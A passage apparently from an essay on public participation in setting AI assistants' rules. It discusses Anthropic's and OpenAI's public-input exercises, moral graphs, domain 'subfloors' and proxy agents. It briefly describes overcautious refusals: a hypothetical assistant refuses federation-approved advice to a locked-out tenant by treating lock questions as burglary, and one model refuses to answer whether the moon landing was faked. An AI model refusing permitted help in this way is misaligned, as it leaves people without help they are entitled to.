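The Elo scores come from raters who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The last row has an ambiguous label because the paper describes the 22-point difference inconsistently. The text presents it as a harmlessness score, the table labels it "harmfulness", and the text then describes it as one model being slightly more helpful. The ambiguity matters little because the difference is small. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

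The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information to answer. The model with the public's constitution was less biased than the other model in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on disability may have helped. But bias was lower in every category, so a more general explanation is also plausible. The public had asked for an objective and impartial assistant, and a model trained to be impartial may be more likely to respond that the question cannot be answered.

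The results on political questions give this explanation some support. The public's constitution came from a nearly representative sample, but the model with that constitution declined to give an opinion more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. People may want an assistant that keeps out of politics, so resemblance to the public is a poor test of whether a model does what the public asked.

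Two of the researchers wrote prompts meant to bring out differences between the models that a user would notice. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. When a user complained about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line, the first model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, and the second said that negative judgements about the shopper would not be constructive. These examples show that the models sometimes behave differently, but not how often, because they were chosen to show a difference.

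Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of adherence. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and write that such trade-offs will need much more human input. Klingefjord and colleagues list two statements from the exercise that illustrate the problem. One would have the AI actively rectify historical injustices, and the other would have it remain unbiased and state only proven facts. If someone asks whether a city should compensate families for past discrimination, the model's answer could be quite different depending on which statement it prioritizes.

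Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of replacing it with the public's. According to the documentation for Claude 3, a 2024 model, the company added one principle from this research to its constitution, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec Ranker

OpenAI started from its own rules, the Model Spec, and asked people whether they agreed with the rules' effects. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025, its *Collective alignment* reported the results of a survey of about the same size.

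Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec, which is long. Instead, they ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 invented user requests, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

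This is a much better way to find out what people want than asking whether they favour honesty, but fewer people judge each request. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, a listing of the data that OpenAI released, gives 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 requests by 1,012 people. Each request therefore had about 17 judges on average, fewer than the forty tenants who attended the association's workshop.

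OpenAI compared participants' rankings with those of a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that is given the Spec and ranks the same four responses according to it. The main results use GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

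The 80% agreement is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. People may rank the responses in the same order as the Ranker but for different reasons. The Spec also leaves much open to interpretation, and OpenAI notes that the Ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influences how it interprets the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes.

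Rankings also depend on which responses people are offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences vary substantially more than the responses of leading models. People who rank four similar answers cannot show that they would prefer a different kind. OpenAI tried to avoid this by having a model write responses from several points of view, but these were still a model's versions of those views.

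### Which changes OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's researchers used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept proposals that brought the Ranker's order closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the assistant to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But reading every response will not be practical with many more participants.

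The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two commercial summaries of the results, report the same main decisions.

| Subject | Participants' view | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | The existing wording was open to misreading | Adopted, as a clarification |
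| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work |

According to OwnYourAI, the earlier text already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording specifies content for an unspecified or broad audience and adds that the topic does not matter, even if it is a particular politician or party. Both points appear in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). It lists a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an acceptable response, and a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor as an unacceptable request. Erotica remained off limits in most contexts, although OpenAI was exploring how to allow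 it for adults.

The October text also includes an example in which the assistant criticises "conversion therapy" as outdated and harmful, with a note that the assistant may criticise pseudoscientific practices. The survey may have prompted this example, which corresponds to one of its areas of disagreement, but the Spec does not give a source.

OpenAI adopted the change that clarified an existing rule, but not the two proposals that would have let the assistant do something new. It had explained that it was less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy. The rules on political manipulation and erotica both belong to levels that developers and users cannot override. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules that others could not later change.

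OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Participants considered each request on its own, and a letter to one neighbour looks fairly harmless. Nobody can see from a single example the danger that a campaign could produce a million of them. People who ranked stories in isolation also had no occasion to think about children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent. A company that knows about these risks should not ignore them because they were missing from a survey.

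OpenAI could have described the risks to participants and asked them again. It never showed them the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also accepts that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough. On Arnstein's ladder, this process counts as consultation. OpenAI did at least disclose in its published results that it turned down some popular proposals.

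### Criteria written by the crowd

The criteria participants wrote may prove more useful than their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same OpenAI study to build a list of criteria for each request. Removing unclear and irrelevant entries left 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

The full lists show where participants disagreed. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. To score a response, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating, from −10 to 10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They add up the results for the criteria that the response meets and divide by the highest achievable total. Before the division, a criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes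 6 × 2 = 12, and one that only its author rated, at 10, contributes 10.

A second, shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the group's dominant views. For example, one user asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The shorter version requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, but it also requires the assistant to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional beliefs would hardly see that affirmation as neutral. Two criteria can look compatible to most of a group because most of its members share the moral view behind them.

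In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. About 300 of them had not taken part before. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. One would expect this if individuals differ a good deal but the group has recognisable tendencies.

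These criteria are much more specific than the public's constitution from 2023. One requires an answer about universal basic income to cite real trials, which anyone can check. But the criteria are hard to apply to other requests, because each list was written for a single one. The list for the parent requires three conversation starters and a short script, but gives no guidance for a teacher with a similar question. Someone would have to work out which features of the cases matter and write a more general rule, as the PolicyPad groups did by hand.

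### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect detailed values without tying them to one response. They also wanted to give knowledgeable participants more influence without deciding in advance who they were. They tested their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a user seeking advice about abortion.

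First, a chatbot interviews each participant about what an assistant should consider in its answer. If someone replies with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about a meaningful choice the person has made and what they paid attention to in making it. The chatbot leaves out considerations that are merely practical. If the person chose a restaurant for a meal with an old friend, for example, it would leave out whether the place was open but keep the wish for somewhere quiet enough for a close conversation, because that wish reflects a value.

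The chatbot then summarises the answers on a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The list can distinguish people who mean different things by the same word. One card about honesty covers matching a statement to the strength of the evidence, another covers phrasing things so that the listener will not misunderstand, and a third covers speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

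Finally, participants see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in a particular situation. Value B counts as wiser than value A if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A, because B captures what was important about A or balances it with something else. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one card to another, labelled with the situation, and the arrows form the moral graph.

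For the tenants, one card might be about letting members make their own decisions, and another about making sure they understand the risks first. Both could have come from someone who first said "respect". If most members judged the second card wiser for somebody about to withhold rent, the graph would record that judgment for that situation, and it could record the opposite for a member choosing paint. A constitution made of separate principles cannot record which value should take priority in each situation.

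Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Many said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterwards. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest. If this holds up in other settings, it would mean that an ordinary group can recognise expertise it does not have.

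Three questions are not enough to establish that. People prejudiced against a minority could also judge its values less wise, and the graph would record that judgement like any other. The high approval figures are encouraging, but Parisi and colleagues found that people may trust a process even while it shifts their choices. Here a language model conducted the interviews and wrote the cards, so people may have endorsed a well-phrased version of something they only partly meant.

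It is also unclear how well a model could use the cards. A developer can easily check whether a response qualifies a claim to match the evidence, but the card on speaking authentically includes "sensations of openness or constriction", which nobody could check for in a transcript. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so their 2024 study measures how people felt about the process and its product but has no results on an assistant's behaviour.

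### Who writes the companies' rules in 2026

Employees still write the rules of the leading assistants. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. A group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had made many changes because of public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and exercises like the 2025 survey. Internal problems, changes in safety policy and new products also lead to revisions. At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing of Claude's current constitution. At both companies, outsiders can influence the text but cannot approve or block it.

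OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible among its staff, especially when people write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Employees can do this over months, with the draft in front of them and colleagues to argue with. The survey's participants ranked responses alone and never saw the proposed wording. Given the same time, text and chance to argue, they might have agreed on harder questions, or at least understood the company's refusals.

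Public influence is also hard to trace. The October 2025 Model Spec includes the revised sentence on political content but does not note that survey participants helped prompt the revision. It does mention that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version appeared in 2024. Adding a similar note beside each rule that came from the public would take OpenAI little effort and would let participants see what became of their answers.

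### Public exercises and workshops compared

The public exercises reached more people than the workshops, and Collective Constitutional AI and the moral graph study used samples designed to reflect a whole population. The encyclopedia's editors and PolicyPad's experts had more time for each rule and helped word it. The time available for deliberation does not depend only on the number of participants. The moral graph study held long interviews with 500 people, and OpenAI's staff deliberate at length without involving the public. STELA falls between the public exercises and the workshops because its 44 participants discussed responses in small groups but left the writing to researchers.

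None of the five exercises in the table measured how often an assistant follows each rule it produced. OpenAI's later tests cover the Model Spec as a whole, so they do not isolate the changes made in response to the survey.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Moral graph | Encyclopedia workshop | PolicyPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 500 US adults | 4 senior editors | 22 experts in 8 groups |
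| Depth | About 38 votes each, no discussion | 5 to 20 requests each, with reasons, no discussion | An interview with a chatbot, then comparisons of values | Editing and discussion in a group | Two 25-minute drafting tasks in a group |
| Handling of conflict | Keeps what both opinion groups support and leaves clashes to the model | Focuses on shared preferences, then internal review | Records which value is wiser in which situation | Discussion, with an order of priority if needed | Discussion only |
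| Specificity | Mostly broad principles | Precise judgements of cases, few changes to the rules | Detailed values for particular situations | Twelve rules on style and content | Rules with conditions and exceptions |
| Final authority | The researchers | OpenAI | The researchers, with no deployer involved | The encyclopedia's management | The researchers, with no deployer involved |
| Demonstrated effect on behaviour | Less bias on one test, similar ability | Clearer wording in the Model Spec, no separate test of behaviour | Not tested | A new answer format | Experts saw responses change as they edited |

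## From a small group to millions of users

The forty tenants could write a good rule about withheld rent because they know their landlords, their caseworkers and the sort of letter members send. A general assistant answers tenants and landlords all over the world, and almost none of them have heard of the forty tenants. A company could copy the tenants' rule into its own specification in a day, but that would raise three questions.

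- Fit: does the rule suit other users? In some places the law lets tenants withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs, and a warning about eviction could scare them out of using that right.
- Authority: may the forty bind people who did not choose them and cannot replace them?
- Repetition: can a group redo the work often enough, when companies replace their models and legislatures change the law?

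Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, a housing lawyer might write a rule that suits every tenant in the country but have no right to impose it, while an elected panel might have that right but pass a rule that soon goes out of date.

### The participatory ceiling

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that people affected by a general-purpose model can have only limited power over it. They reviewed ratings of responses, public rule-writing such as Collective Constitutional AI, red teaming (in which outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses) and projects with particular groups, such as maternal health workers. Most of these efforts stayed in the two lowest modes on Delgado and colleagues' scale, consult and include. Participants could comment on a model's behaviour, but they could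 not decide what data it used, where companies deployed it or whether it was built at all. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling".

They give two reasons for it. The first is that companies have little incentive to share control, because they answer to shareholders, rarely face liability for what others do with their models, and expose themselves to criticism when they invite advocacy groups in. The second, which would apply even if a charity owned the model, is that a general model has to work everywhere, whereas people know most about the places where they live and work. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for all users.

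OpenAI's 2025 survey slightly weakens this second argument because its participants judged concrete responses and still helped clarify a general rule. But probably few of them knew much about polygyny in rural Senegal.

Suresh and colleagues propose moving much of the participation from the general model, or foundation, to two layers above it. Nonprofits, unions or local governments would own a "subfloor" for each domain, with its own data, tests, standards and complaints procedures. Above that, the "surface" consists of particular applications, which the people affected can adapt or refuse. One of their examples is software that transcribes medical appointments and drafts the notes. Patient organisations would pool recordings of different dialects and accents, which no single clinic could collect, and list the risks to audit. Each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use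 the software. This example and their other two, on journalism and finance, are hypothetical, though they discussed each with an expert in the field.

### Housing advice as a test case

Suppose that tenants' associations and advice charities in one country form a federation to run such a layer for housing.

| Layer | Who decides | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The AI company | General abilities, manners, forbidden uses |
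| Subfloor | The federation | When to warn about losing a home, examples of risky steps, shared test messages, current law |
| Surface | One association and its members | The caseworker's number, when to stop drafting letters, whether to have an assistant at all |

The federation would help most with fit. Hundreds of associations could try the forty tenants' rule on their own cases. Somebody would soon notice that court papers about a parking fine trigger it, and one correction would then fix the rule for every association. The federation could also help with authority if each association voted to adopt, amend or reject the rule. The forty tenants would propose the rule and attach the cases behind it, and other tenants would be bound only by their own association's vote.

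Some disagreements should remain after this process. *Living constitutions* suggests marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the text records lasting disagreement instead of hiding it. The federation could mark the duty to mention eviction as settled, and the choice of whether to warn before or after the letter as contested. Associations would then know which parts to discuss themselves.

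The scheme has at least three weaknesses. A large federation's officers may be nearly as remote from a tenant as the company is, and Suresh and colleagues warn that a layer with too wide a remit could centralise power again. Domains also overlap, and their rules can conflict. If a member writes that she will hurt herself if she loses her flat, the housing rule requires the legal risk in the first two sentences, while the PolicyPad clinicians wanted crisis numbers with little other text. Someone outside both groups has to decide which rule comes first, and Suresh and colleagues leave open how to draw such boundaries. Finally, the layer reaches only people who use an assistant built on it, so a tenant who opens a general chatbot gets only the company's rules.

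### When the company's rules override the domain's

A landlord illegally changes the locks while a tenant is at work. The federation's lawyers have approved advice on how she can lawfully get back in, including when she may call a locksmith. But the company's model treats questions about opening locked doors as possible signs of burglary, so the assistant refuses to answer.

The federation cannot overrule the company's hard rules. It can reword its instructions, complain, find another supplier or run an openly released model itself. Suresh and colleagues compare the company to the owner of an app store, who sets conditions and can remove any app that breaks them. They want companies to stay "porous" to demands from the domains, but companies have no duty to do so. Their journalism example shows what might make companies listen. Individual writers cannot afford to sue over the use of their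 work as training data, but a union could negotiate payment for all of them. Like the Māori speakers with their recordings, the writers would have something that companies want. A housing federation mainly has customers to offer, and perhaps a good set of tests.

The company does have a good reason to keep its power to override. A landlords' federation might want an assistant that doesn't mention tenants' rights, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that tools under community control could help people adapt models for abuse. As a reasonable compromise, the company could publish the rules that no domain can change and answer appeals, with reasons, by a fixed date. The tenants' federation should also include lockouts in its tests, so that it finds out about the refusal before a locked-out tenant does.

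### Models that vote on food donations

Participation by proxy is meant to avoid the problem of distance by including everyone, at least in simulated form. Researchers collect a person's judgements, build a model that predicts them, and use its predictions as that person's input when they are absent.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, so somebody had to weigh need against distance.

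The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Software used these choices to build a model of how much each factor mattered to that participant. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who finished, 10 chose the model to represent them and 5 chose their own rule.

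The two methods sometimes produced different values for the same person. One employee gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons as the more realistic one. A workshop that uses only one method may therefore record different values than another method would have.

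For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, the first in each ranking gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points, against 2 for A and 1 for C. Almost all participants wanted some groups to count for more than others. On average they gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were three staff members and six donors, each staff member's model had about eight times the weight of a donor's.

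*WeBuildAI* reports a test on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, was 42 for the participants' models and 68 for the dispatchers. The models also chose recipients in poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are good, but they come from a simulation that compared the models with busy dispatchers who tended to pick recipients they remembered. An algorithm designed by two experts might have done just as well.

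The clients who eat the food had no models of their own. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for clients. Proxy models can save participants' time, but they don't represent people who were never recruited.

The method also depends on a fixed list of options that differ in a few measurable ways, and the possible replies to a tenant with mould in the bedroom don't form such a list. Language models make it possible to represent people in words instead, and to have their representatives argue.

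### Agents that deliberate for people

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reported the largest test so far of this idea among the studies discussed here. They asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets for AI safety. On deepfakes, for example, the money could go to detection tools, public education, penalties or removing content. Each person went through three processes, on a different topic each time:

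- Direct discussion: the person argued with four AI agents that played members of the public, while another AI drafted the budget.
- Pluralistic agents: an agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf in a group of agents.
- Single AI: one AI interviewed the person, added mock interviews with four invented people and wrote the budget alone.

On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but Anthis and colleagues calculate that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

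The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire that people completed after each process. Pluralistic agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it, so the agents recovered about 68% of the gap between the two (0.26 ÷ 0.38). They recovered less on the other two measures of satisfaction, about 58% when people compared all three processes at the end and only 40% in ratings during the processes.

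Poor representation does not seem to explain the gap, since people generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and adjusting for perceived accuracy accounted for almost none of it. Some may want to take part themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which activities people would hand to AI, found that they value taking part for its own sake as well as for the result. People also learn from taking part. Participants' own budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average after direct discussion, compared with 13.9 after their agents had argued for them.

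Even the direct discussion was with AI, so none of this compares agents with a workshop. When Anthis and colleagues asked how agents would compare with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split.

#### Unequal influence

An agent's influence also depended on its instructions. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people and measured how close each final budget came to what each person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settled on 30/30/20/20, the budgets would be 90% alike, because a tenth of the money had moved. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of four other models.

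In a second set of 6,000 discussions, with only Google's models, having an agent in the group brought the final budget 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's wishes. Telling the agent to state numbers added about 2.5 points, and moving it from the most cooperative setting to the least added about 3. A tenant who knows these tricks could gain a good deal over a neighbour who doesn't. Organisers could fix the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, but nobody has yet tested whether these make influence fairer.

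#### Writing rules by proxy

The budgets replaced an earlier task that was closer to writing a specification. In 1,000 discussions, agents drafted rules for groups of AI agents that work together. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. The simulated people were easily satisfied too. This looks like the tenants' unanimous vote for "be respectful", so agents, like the tenants, should judge particular responses.

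Agents can also misrepresent a population. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents from the survey records of people who took part in a 2017 public deliberation on two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes of opinion. They had only survey records, whereas Anthis's agents interviewed the people they represented, but the failure is a good reason to check whether agents match the people they represent. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) includes one such check, in which participants answer a follow-up survey and the researcher compares their answers with their agent's. Participants can also ask to edit or delete the agent's description.

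Agents would be most useful to the tenants for finding objections. The association could interview willing members among the other 2,960, have their agents comment on the forty's draft, and then phone the members whose agents objected. The members themselves should still vote. In the rule-writing experiment, Anthis and colleagues did not let agents accept or reject proposals on anyone's behalf, and they recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

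### Several defaults, community models and personal settings

Another approach is to let different groups or users have different rules instead of one shared set. A company could offer several defaults, a community could run its own model, or each user could adjust the assistant.

Defaults already differ between countries. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese law requires generative AI to follow the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. The paper contrasts this with systems that many institutions shape and people can leave. The Chinese case shows that a default can be specific to a country without coming from the people who live under it.

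Community models would give smaller groups a say. In Modular Pluralism, a design described by Laukkonen and colleagues, small models trained for particular communities work alongside a general one, and developers can add a community without retraining the general model. But communities that contribute a model don't necessarily control the system. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) tested systems built from contributed models, but the researchers assembled and ran those systems centrally. The best evidence of communities exercising control themselves still comes from small groups, such as the Discord groups that used Botender.

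A developer could also save everyone time by skipping the workshop and inferring a community's norms from its past behaviour, as *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) does. But the paper acknowledges that this method learns from the people who stayed and can reproduce whatever norms drove others out.

Personal settings largely remove the question of authority, because each user decides only for herself. They suit matters of taste, such as whether Farmer.Chat gives more detail or simpler language, but not rules that protect other people, such as the neighbour whom a member wants to report for subletting. Users also have to anticipate what they will need. A tenant who turned off warnings in the spring because they annoyed her may need one in the autumn, when she is about to stop paying rent.

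Adoption has been slow. Laukkonen and colleagues write that few institutional arrangements for alignment have been tried at scale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers democratic control of alignment, found that major companies had explored such control but not meaningfully adopted it.

### What repetition would cost

| Project | Time asked of each participant |
|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Four to five hours of individual sessions, within a year |
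| Misalignment diaries | Two weeks of notes and a workshop of about three hours |
| STELA | 90 minutes for each focus group, plus written ratings |
| PolicyPad | 50 minutes of drafting |

Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, so each person who finished received roughly $40 to $50. The larger expense was surely the work of an eleven-person research team over a year. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed, so a group that wants to meet every year has to keep recruiting.

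Money might not be the main obstacle, even for a very large assistant. If a company whose assistant has 100 million users held a two-hour workshop of forty people for every 3,000 users, about 1.3 million people would take part. Paying them $10 an hour would cost about $27 million, which a leading AI company could afford. But the company would also need facilitators for 33,000 workshops, and someone would have to reconcile 33,000 sets of rules or build an assistant that could tell which set applied.

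*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue", and Suresh and colleagues point out that the burden of participating often falls on people who have the least time and power.

A new model does not always require a new workshop, because an update might change the assistant's responses but will not change the tenants' views on eviction. The association can rerun its sixty test messages and have the answers marked again, which takes each marker two hours at two minutes an answer. The forty participants need to meet again only if the answers get worse, the law changes, members start to complain or the assistant can do something new. If it could send the letter to the landlord itself, for example, the old tests would not cover whether it should ask the tenant first.
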